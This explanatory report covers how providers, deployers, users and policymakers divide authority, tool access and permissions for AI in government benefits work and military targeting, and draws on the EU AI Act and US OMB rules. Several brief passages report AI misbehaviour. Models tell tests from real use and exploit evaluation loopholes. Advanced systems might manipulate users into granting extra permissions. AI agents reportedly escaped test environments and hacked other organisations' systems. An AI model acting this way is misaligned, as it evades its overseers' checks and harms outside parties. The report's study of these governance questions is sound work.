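# Who decides how much authority and access AI systems get in government and the military

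## The four roles and what each can grant an AI system

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from filing documents to proposing targets for air strikes. Before an AI system starts work, people have to settle which decisions it may shape or make, which tools and databases it can use, and what it may do without asking anyone. Four kinds of actor share those choices. A provider develops the AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer, such as a benefits agency or a military command, puts it to work under its own authority. A user works with it day to day, and a policymaker sets rules that bind many deployments. These actors differ in what they know, what powers they hold and what consequences they face when something goes wrong.

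How dangerous a use of AI is depends on the task as well as the model. Suppose an army uses one language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write) both to transcribe documents in an archive and to help staff assemble a list of targets. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses nearly this pair of cases and classes only the targeting job as high-stakes. Even if the model fails no more often at targeting, a mistake there can kill people, and staff may have little time to catch it before other systems and units act on it. A misread word in an archive can usually be corrected later.

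Both kinds of work already exist. Anthropic's model Claude reached US targeting staff through the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), so the product's name is little guide to the stakes of a given use. Paperwork can be risky too. The Pentagon is starting a pilot in which AI will help manage the classification of military information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*), and software that marks a document at too low a level could expose a secret.

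### What there is to decide

An AI system can inform a decision by summarising a claimant's file, recommend that the agency refuse the claim, or make the decision itself by refusing the claim and sending the letter. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw the legally important line between AI that analyses and presents information, where a person in theory makes the final choice, and AI that makes decisions and carries them out without human approval. In practice, they expect some people to drift into rubber-stamping. This tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubts is called automation bias.

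Even informed observers can classify the same system differently. The Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to "pick targets" in the 2026 war on Iran. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, concluded that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mostly helps staff work with Maven's other components. Maven as a whole does generate targets. So whether "the AI" recommends targets depends on whether the term refers to the model or the whole system, and anyone who grants authority has to specify which one they mean.

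Agentic AI, which plans and acts over many steps, makes the problem harder. Once a person sets a goal, the system chooses how to pursue it, and can call on other AI systems and make payments or start transactions itself. An agency that approves only the goal has raised the system's level of autonomy (how far it acts without a person starting, approving or watching each step), perhaps by more than the agency intended.

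The other choices concern where the system works and what it can touch. Stix and colleagues define three terms:

- **Deployment context** is the combination of the intended use case and the specific environment, for instance information gathering inside an intelligence agency.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system, such as internet access, the ability to run code, or a payment database.
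- **Permissions** are the authorisations under which it may use its capabilities through those affordances.

A social media site illustrates the difference between an affordance and a permission. A system that can open the site has an affordance, but its owners may permit it to read posts and not to publish them. They could also authorise it to publish without connecting it to the site, in which case it can't publish until someone connects it. In a benefits agency, the same distinction separates a system that can look up a payment from one that can change it.

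This matters for safety because the two restrictions fail differently. A system with no connection to the payment database has no direct route to a payment, but if it is connected and only lacks permission to write, preventing a payment depends entirely on the access control working. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises, since one click may have no significant effect and another may confirm a deletion. In the paper's scheme, tools and permissions attach to a system at deployment, after training. Stix and colleagues describe permissions as something developers enable, which seems too narrow for government, where the agency's own administrators will often control the accounts.

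Depth of integration consists of a system's decision-making, affordances and permissions. Limiting each generally reduces risk but, as Stix and colleagues concede, also makes the system less useful. They expect economic and strategic pressure to expand access.

### What each role can see, change and forbid

The provider knows the model best because its staff have seen the training and test results and know at least some of the ways the model fails. But their knowledge has gaps. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

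Providers see much less of what happens after the sale. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) lists facts about a particular action that a provider may not know, including local regulation, contractual obligations and the customer's internal chain of approval. A provider's tests of a model also wouldn't reveal an outdated entry in a customer's target database. In the Iran war, a US missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, that a fence had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

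A provider can retrain the model, build in refusals, and write a usage policy that states what customers may and may not do. If customers reach the model through the provider's servers, it can also change the policy or withdraw the service. But a provider may be unable to detect a use it has forbidden. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) observe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that companies selling AI through their own servers typically run few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend.

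Deployers have roughly the opposite view. They know the task, the data, the local law and the people whom a decision will affect. They choose which databases to connect, which permissions to grant and when a member of staff must approve an action, and they can forbid a use in their own organisation that both the law and the provider allow. Their blind spot lies upstream. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for it: suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; suppliers may be unaware of a risk they have created; and some faults arise only when several suppliers' components interact in live use. (Labels vary here. Reed and colleagues call this organisation the "user" and keep "deployer" for a firm in the middle that adapts the model, whereas the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that puts the system to use.)

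The user sees the case itself, such as a claimant's letter or a satellite image. Users can reword a request, check an output against other evidence, reject it, or raise an alarm. Their refusal usually affects only the case at hand, and they seldom control permissions, though Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra ones. The nearest equivalent in US weapons policy is the operator, defined as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023).

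Policymakers have a broad view of many deployments but detailed knowledge of few. They can prohibit a whole class of uses, or demand tests and reports from everyone under their authority. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds every part of the department, including the military departments and combatant commands, and covers weapons from design to use. Rules this broad become outdated, and in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

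Recipients grant an AI system no authority or access. Reed and colleagues use the term "recipient" for a person who experiences the AI's action without having had any part in producing it, such as a benefits claimant or a member of a family that lives beside a military target.

### Where the roles overlap

An organisation can have more than one role. An agency whose engineers build their own fraud detector, for example, is both provider and deployer. It has both kinds of knowledge and no outside supplier who might refuse.

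In the more tangled case of Maven, Anthropic provides the model, Palantir provides the system that contains it, and the US military deploys the result. Cobbe and colleagues find that actors in such chains may understand little about others even one or two steps away, and that typically nobody controls the whole chain. The deployer can also change while the software stays the same. In March 2026, a letter from Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg set out Maven's transfer from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. A deputy secretary also signed the 2023 weapons directive, so one official can act as both policymaker and deployer.

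A commander is also often both the deployer, who decides how the staff may use a system, and a user, who reads what it produces. The staff are users too, and each person sees a different part of the case. In the targeting process that Defense One describes, the commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of sites that forces must not strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders.

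### Three senses of responsibility

The question of who is responsible has several correct answers, partly because many people are involved and partly because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these meanings by adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Responsibility can be a duty attached to a role, like a caseworker's duty to check a recommended refusal. Porter and colleagues hold that such a duty is fair only if its terms are clear, it fits the need, the person can feasibly carry it out, and it does not conflict with that person's other duties. Expecting someone to take control of an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds is unfair because it isn't feasible. A duty to verify military targets may also be infeasible. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack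 on Iran, according to the Washington Post report carried in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). At that pace, a duty to verify every target is fair only if the command supplies enough people and time.

It can also mean answerability, where others may rightly ask a person to explain what happened. Porter and colleagues hold that this requires the person to have helped cause the outcome, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and been reasonably able to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires a failure to meet a standard that others could reasonably expect, so an official can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Institutions formalize answerability by requiring an actor to account for its actions to a regulator or another body that can impose consequences.

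Finally, legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In the tort of negligence, for example, a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Porter and colleagues leave out public law, which regulates public bodies. This is a large omission in the case of a benefits agency.

On this account, a role duty is necessary for liability or blame but not enough for either. An AI system can have tasks but not legal or moral duties, so an agency cannot transfer its responsibility to the software. Responsibility can instead fall on the nearest person, whom Porter and colleagues, borrowing a term, call a "liability sink". Their example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried liability. Prosecutors said that the company was not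 criminally liable, and it settled the family's civil case out of court. Porter and colleagues argue that attention to the driver can hide failures further up the chain.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight covers all the arrangements by which people can understand, correct, override or stop a system. A common shorthand for it places a person in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the shorthand to the Pentagon's categories of weapon:

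- With a human **in the loop**, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch belong here.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon can engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

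The civilian equivalents would be a caseworker who approves each payment, a supervisor who watches payments go out and can stop them, or a system that sends payments without anyone approving or monitoring them.

These labels describe how people arrange to use a machine as much as the machine itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones, which the defence company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop" because a drone can run the whole mission cycle while a person supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the person in the loop. A change of policy could allow the drone to engage without that call, since it already has the capability.

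The vocabulary can also mislead. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people think it requires a human in the loop for weapons, a belief that Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts among the myths about the directive. Defense One reports that department policy still requires humans to select all targets. That may describe how staff use Maven, but it does not match the Congressional Research Service's account of the directive. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only drafts a target list appears to fall outside it, even if the list strongly influences the strike. Even when a person is in the loop, they may approve everything the system proposes. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that at talks in Geneva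 in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is meant to address the quality of the judgment as well as the person's place in the loop.

### Who usually makes which choice

Imagine one claim for a disability benefit, and one proposed target that passes through the steps in Defense One's account. The choices would usually fall like this:

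| Choice | Who usually makes it | Benefits claim | Target recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone may use AI in this way | Policymaker | Legislators decide whether software may refuse a claim without a person | Senior defence officials set the rules on human judgment over force |
| What the model refuses and which uses its terms exclude | Provider | The supplier's usage policy bars fully automated refusals | The model's developer bars certain weapons uses |
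| Whether the system informs, recommends or decides | Deployer, within policymakers' rules | The agency lets it recommend an award | The command lets it propose targets and reserves selection to people |
| Affordances | Deployer, often with a contractor | The agency connects it to claim files and the payment database | The command connects it to imagery, intelligence databases and the no-strike list |
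| Permissions | Deployer | It may read payment records and may not change them | It may add a candidate to the list and may not issue an order |
| Whether to act on this output | User | A caseworker checks the medical evidence, then accepts or rejects the recommendation | Intelligence staff check the site, a lawyer advises, and the commander selects or rejects the target |

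## Which role should make which decision

Deployers usually make most of the choices about what an AI system can access and do, but providers and elected authorities can also make serious claims to the final say. Each of the three bases its claim on different grounds.

### Five tests

Two of the tests concern competence: who has the information the decision depends on, and who can act on it in time. The two should be considered together. Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. A provider may know that its model sometimes invents medical evidence but be unable to stop a particular agency's letter, while the agency could stop the letter but may not know about the fault.

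Another test for who should decide is who bears the consequences, on the theory that people take more care when they suffer from their own mistakes. This test can be ambiguous because one decision can affect several parties in different ways. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish the people who decide about a risk from those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. An agency that wrongly stops a disability payment may face an appeal and bad publicity, but it may even save money, while the claimant goes without.

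The remaining tests, which concern entitlement, are whether the public has authorised this actor to exercise this power, through elections or legislation, and whether the people affected can hold the actor to account. On accountability, Douglas and colleagues borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory to argue that people who depend on someone else's decisions about a risk, and have no say in them, are in danger of being dominated. Buddeberg (2026) argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility includes justifying an action to everyone it affects, with reasons they can understand. A mandate does not guarantee accountability, because a minister with a clear mandate can still leave a claimant without any explanation.

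No formula combines the five tests, but some of the gaps they expose are easier to fix than others. A deployer that lacks information can get it if the provider discloses it, but a provider cannot gain a public mandate through expertise.

### The case for the provider

A provider may be the only organisation that can spot a dangerous new capability before a model is released, and some releases can't be undone. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people in the company's position suspected years ago that AI would reshape all of public policy, while most policymakers saw it as something closer to the latest consumer app.

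In this essay, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants governments to have the power to block the release of a model that fails. This would take the final decision away from the provider, so the essay is a poor example of "frontier-provider sovereignty", the view that the companies with the most capable models should have privileged authority over how those models are governed. Wang nonetheless treats it as the clearest public statement of that view. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better example, since the company's own thresholds, risk reports and executives largely determine whether a model goes ahead.

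The strongest objection to provider authority is that the company judging a model's danger also earns money from releasing it, and outsiders have trouble checking its judgment. Wang cites Stanford figures showing that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40. If the reason to trust providers is that they know more than others, withholding that knowledge weakens the case for trusting them.

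Giving providers authority also concentrates the risk of error. In most institutions, several people handle an important judgment and can catch each other's mistakes. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that a model trained to refuse requests on principle lacks this protection, because everyone who shaped its judgment did so through a single artefact. If that judgment is wrong, it may be wrong in every agency that uses the model.

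### The case for the deployer

Wang would instead give final authority over an action to the organisation that authorises it and answers for it. Wang calls the AI provider's position "authority without consequence". Suppose an AI agent is about to send evidence to an outside law firm. The provider's software may detect only a file transfer, but the deployer can find out whether the account is corporate or personal, whether anyone has approved this recipient, and whether the approval covers this case.

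Reed and colleagues, whose project receives funding from Microsoft, reach a similar position from the study of regulation. They would keep the deployer primarily responsible because it governs the setting in which the AI acts, even though it can't control everything the AI does. They would also hold suppliers accountable, according to what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

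To compare the two models of authority, Wang uses six criteria (the paper announces five and then lists six):

| Wang's criterion | What it asks | Provider authority | Deployer authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their institutional setting? | Moderate | Strong |
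| Runtime portability | Does the control still work across different vendors' software? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Is there a record of the action, the rules applied and the review? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Does it make use of early knowledge about a model's dangers? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving still more power to a few companies? | Weak | Strong |

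The deployer wins on five of the six criteria, but the comparison is not quite neutral. Wang works at Ond Holdings, a company in Toronto, and recommends Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a scheme from Wang's own earlier work that attaches a portable record of approvals and outcomes to each action. The criteria include portability and evidence, which the scheme is designed to supply. Wang acknowledges that this creates a risk of bias. A bigger problem for governments is that none of the criteria covers a public mandate or the people affected by the decision. That omission may be tolerable when a company decides where to send its files, but it is serious when an agency's decision determines whether someone can pay the rent.

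Wang also classifies public frameworks from five jurisdictions by whether they lean towards providers or deployers. Wang rates the European Union's as mixed, leaning towards providers, because it gives providers substantial duties but also gives deployers some. The risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, is rated as strongly favouring deployers because organisations adapt it to their own uses and tolerance for risk. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI gets the same rating because it holds the organisations that deploy agents accountable. Wang places Japan's guidelines on the deployer side too, since they are addressed to businesses that use AI, and Canada's framework in the middle, since it gives developers and managers complementary roles.

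The comparison shows convincingly that none of the five gives providers sole authority over what their customers do. It is weaker evidence that governments have chosen to give that authority to deployers. NIST's framework and Canada's code are voluntary, and Japan's guidelines ask businesses to take countermeasures voluntarily. Guidance written for organisations that use AI naturally focuses on what those organisations should do, and it does not necessarily settle who prevails when a provider and a deployer disagree.

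Wang concludes that the provider, or some other upstream authority, should decide whether to release a dangerous capability or connect it to dangerous tools. The deployer should decide whether its own rules allow a particular action. Where both kinds of risk are material, both parties should have to consent. Wang limits the claim to business settings and thinks it is strongest where an organisation uses several vendors and its actions have local legal consequences.

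The strongest objection to deployer authority is that deployers may use it without knowing about a system's hidden faults. Wang replies that such faults call for better disclosure by providers but don't justify handing over the deployer's decisions. That is right in principle, but it works only if providers disclose the faults. An IBM survey that Wang cites found that two-thirds of the technology chiefs it questioned were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang reads this as a case for giving deployers more authority, but it is also evidence that many of them could not yet use it well.

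### The case for elected authorities

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that decisions about government power should go through a democratic process, not depend on how a company designs its product. Rozenshtein's analogy is that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. A company may still decline to sell, and the government may buy elsewhere. The argument doesn't depend on trusting the current government. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine an administration in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

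A provider's refusal restrains a government only until it finds another provider, but legislation can bind the government no matter who supplies the model.

The argument from legitimacy supports decisions by a legislature much better than decisions by a department acting where the legislature has set no rules. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, Lawfare reported, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, objected to any company dictating policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". According to Rozenshtein, Congress has passed some reporting requirements and governance structures, but no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. Tillipman (2026) adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a contract permits "any lawful use", the government is the first and often the only interpreter of what is lawful at the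 moment of use.

The obvious complaint about legislatures is that they are slow and poorly informed. Amodei, who favours regulation, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that Congress can take several years to act. Expertise is also hard to hire. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many tasks besides enforcement. METR, a private evaluator that concentrates on the risks of AI agents, had 30. The AI Office offered $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 at the European offices of leading AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000, so part of the gap comes from how much the EU chooses to pay.

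These limits are a reason against having legislators set individual permissions, but they matter much less for broad questions. Parliament doesn't need to know how a model works to decide whether software may ever cut off a person's income. A harder problem is that a majority may authorise mistreatment of people who have few votes or none. Those people need courts and rights of appeal even when the government has a mandate.

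### Duties that fit the role

BSA, the software industry's trade association, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) for dividing duties according to what each role knows. It distinguishes developers, deployers and integrators, the companies that put a model into a product and know what they changed. Because deployers see how the system is actually used, BSA considers them best placed to arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. It points to privacy law, which already distinguishes the organisation that decides how and why to process personal data from the contractor that processes it on instruction.

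Critics argue that dividing responsibility between roles can be convenient for companies. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) accuse companies of passing responsibility to individual users. They cite, for example, ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This leaves users to verify answers that the product gives in a confident, persuasive tone. They do not excuse individual misuse, and they accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing invented material.

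The two sides are partly addressing different situations. Maitra and colleagues write mostly about consumers, while BSA assigns duties to companies. But the same transfer of responsibility can happen inside a government. Suppose a provider writes in its manual that a person must review every output, and the agency forwards the instruction to its caseworkers. Everyone then has a duty that fits their role on paper, but the safeguard is a caseworker with no time and no access to the evidence.

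Commercial interests push in this direction. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's summary of a meeting in Singapore, reports that participants described developers who want to sell models without liability for what deployers do, and deployers who want no liability for what they can't control. Participants also debated whether a model is more like a raw material or a manufactured component. The more a developer's design choices shape how the final product behaves, the more the developer resembles a component maker, and the stronger the case for tracing a fault back to the developer.

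BSA is right that a duty should go to someone who can perform it, but its argument wrongly treats the existing distribution of knowledge as fixed. Deployers lack insight into training partly because suppliers withhold it, and a law can change that. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that, in practice, an organisation can have a formal duty to manage an agent's risks without timely information or the technical means to monitor and override the agent. A rule that assigns a duty to one role should therefore also require the other roles to supply whatever that role needs to perform it.

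### The problem of many hands

Even a sensible division of decisions can leave nobody in control of the whole process. Suppose a provider updates a model, a contractor adjusts the model's instructions, an agency connects an old database, and a caseworker approves the resulting letter. Each step may be reasonable by itself, yet the claimant may still lose a payment that the law guarantees. It is then hard to determine who is responsible for the outcome, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

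The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts, she found the problem at several levels. A company may have nobody responsible for every development decision, and within it separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often on top of software from elsewhere. As a result of such modular construction, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), actors accept responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm further along the chain. Buddeberg, following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, lists the excuses people can offer if responsibility means only individual liability: they didn't know enough, they were working for someone else, or they were powerless in a larger process. A provider, a caseworker and an agency could each offer one of these excuses, and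 all of them might be true.

Organisations have long used a chain of command to settle who bears ultimate responsibility, whoever did the work. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that systems made of several AI agents have no equivalent. The coordinating agent has nominal authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, and the agents that do the work lack the wider context. An army has a firmer chain of command than almost any other institution, but it does not extend to engineers at a provider or contractor.

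Naming people in advance helps. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) examined 16 sets of ethical guidelines and found that their requirements included a continuous chain of responsibility covering every role in designing and implementing a system. Information also has to pass along that chain. Reed and colleagues describe how the UK's financial regulator requires firms that outsource IT to secure disclosure, cooperation and access from their suppliers. Suppliers responded by offering contract terms written for financial services. A government could put the same obligation on its agencies, but it would still miss some contributors. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of the tools an AI agent uses often fall outside the EU law's categories of model and system provider.

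### Releasing a model

The provider of a powerful model has the best early information for deciding whether to release it, and only the provider can hold it back. A benefits agency can decline to adopt the model but has no realistic way to test whether it helps people make biological weapons. However, the release may affect people who have never dealt with the provider and did not choose its executives.

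The provider should therefore be free to withhold a model, but it should not have the final say on releasing the most dangerous ones. Independent testers can narrow the information gap, and a public authority can hold a veto. This is close to Amodei's proposal, which also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That protection matters because governments can already intervene. On 12 June 2026, a day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Published grounds and a route of appeal for such restrictions are as necessary as a check on providers' releases.

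### Letting a system stop benefit payments

Here the deployer's knowledge is more useful. The agency has the claimant's file, knows the rules, and controls whether the software can change a payment record. Wang's framework would let the agency make the final decision. However, although the agency is accountable for wrongly stopping a payment, it is the claimant who goes without the money and can't switch to another benefits office.

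The legislature should decide whether software may stop a payment without a person's decision, and what notice, reasons and appeal a claimant must receive. Within those limits, the agency should decide how much of the work to hand over to the software, and the provider should disclose known faults. If the law requires a person to decide, the agency should enforce that by not giving the software permission to stop payments. Reed and colleagues argue that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions are not enough without technical limits on what it can do. The caseworker's approval must also be a real decision, which for Buddeberg means that the caseworker understands the proposal, can weigh the legal and moral considerations, and has enough time to examine it critically. If the agency can't provide those conditions, it is in effect letting the software decide.

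### Letting a system rank targets

When a command is striking hundreds of sites a day, even a system that only ranks targets, rather than selecting them, influences which ones staff examine and which they never reach. The command has the intelligence and the ability to act, but its information can be badly wrong, as the outdated record of the school in Minab showed.

The accountability test is hardest to meet in this case. A government gets its mandate from its own citizens, but people living near a proposed target are usually foreigners who cannot vote it out or easily take it to court. Their protection depends on the law of war and on whether legislators, investigators and military lawyers enforce it. Elected authorities therefore have reason to set the conditions for ranking targets in public, before a war, and to require records that someone outside the command can inspect. Just Security's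 *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines the safeguards in several proposals on military AI that members of Congress put forward in 2026.

Within such rules, the command should decide whether to use a model's target ranking, and a commander should answer for each strike. The provider's role comes mostly before that. It can refuse to supply the model for this purpose, and if it agrees, it should disclose where the model is unreliable. It lacks the military intelligence and the mandate to approve individual targets. The technical limits it builds into the model may still be useful. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that a company's guardrails cannot replace a state's legal duty to review new weapons, but can add a layer of precaution.

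## Limits set by law and policy in civilian government

Several governments have rules on how civilian agencies may use AI, and the rules differ in how much they leave to the deployer. The EU's AI Act is a law that sets separate duties for providers and deployers. US federal agencies work under memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. Canada bases the human role in a decision on how badly the decision could affect someone. The EU and US rules both leave military and national security systems to other rules.

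### What the AI Act asks of each role

The Act bans a few practices, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, and no agency can waive these bans. Most of the duties that matter to government apply to a longer list of "high-risk" uses. One entry covers AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Others cover education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure.

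Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. It can build these safeguards into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The provider therefore has a large say in what a caseworker's screen shows and which controls it has, even if the provider never sees a claimant's file.

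The EU AI Act rarely specifies how many people must check an AI system's output. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance. Two people must normally separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can relax this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

The deployer then chooses who oversees the system. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the deployer to pick people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. It must tell people when the system plays a part in a decision about them.

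Article 26 also preserves the deployer's considerable freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight the provider has specified. For example, neither article limits how many cases a caseworker may review in an hour.

Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess how most kinds of high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment covers how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body must notify a national supervisory authority of the results but doesn't need its approval, so the body that wants the system also judges whether its effects are acceptable.

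Under Article 25, an agency becomes a system's provider, with all of a provider's design and testing duties, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, an agency might buy a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters and later have it assess claims. The original supplier must then give the agency the information and technical access it needs, unless the supplier had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. An agency that ignores such a term takes on a provider's duties without a right to the supplier's help.

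### When the duties start, and who enforces them

Most of this is not yet in force. In July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has separate deadlines in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Article 27 assessment depends on the same list of uses, so it is delayed too, as Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* predicted before the amendment passed.

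Other parts of the Act kept to the original timetable. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act began to apply generally in August 2026, apart from provisions with their own dates. Two new prohibitions followed on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Agencies planning for 2027 are still waiting for the final version.

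The EU AI Act is more lenient toward government than business in two ways. Its 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance, and it lets each member state decide whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. A country could exempt its benefits agency from fines entirely, while the private supplier of the agency's software would still be subject to them.

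The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models on which many such systems run. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them and share information with customers. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick.

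The Act may soon face its first big test. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach.

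The European Commission's powers over AI models don't cover which permissions an agency gives them. The Commission could remove an unsafe model from every benefits office in Europe at once, but national authorities would have to decide whether one office had connected a permitted model to the wrong database.

### What US agencies must do

The main US document is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. Its safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to public programmes, health and safety, critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. Human oversight alone does not remove a system from this category.

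OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, words the test slightly differently, as "the primary basis" for a decision. This wording would cover fewer systems, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. M-25-22 defers to M-25-21 for the definition, so the broader wording should prevail.

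M-25-21 also has a list of uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact if they meet the "principal basis" test. It includes crime forecasting, risk assessments of people seeking asylum, hiring decisions, and detecting fraud against government services. For any high-impact use, the agency must:

- **Test before deployment** in conditions that reflect the real task. If it can't see the model or code, it can query the system and study the answers.
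- **Complete an impact assessment** covering purpose, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
- **Monitor the system in use**, with periodic human review, for harm and for changes in the system or its setting.
- **Train and assess the operators** on the particular system they use.
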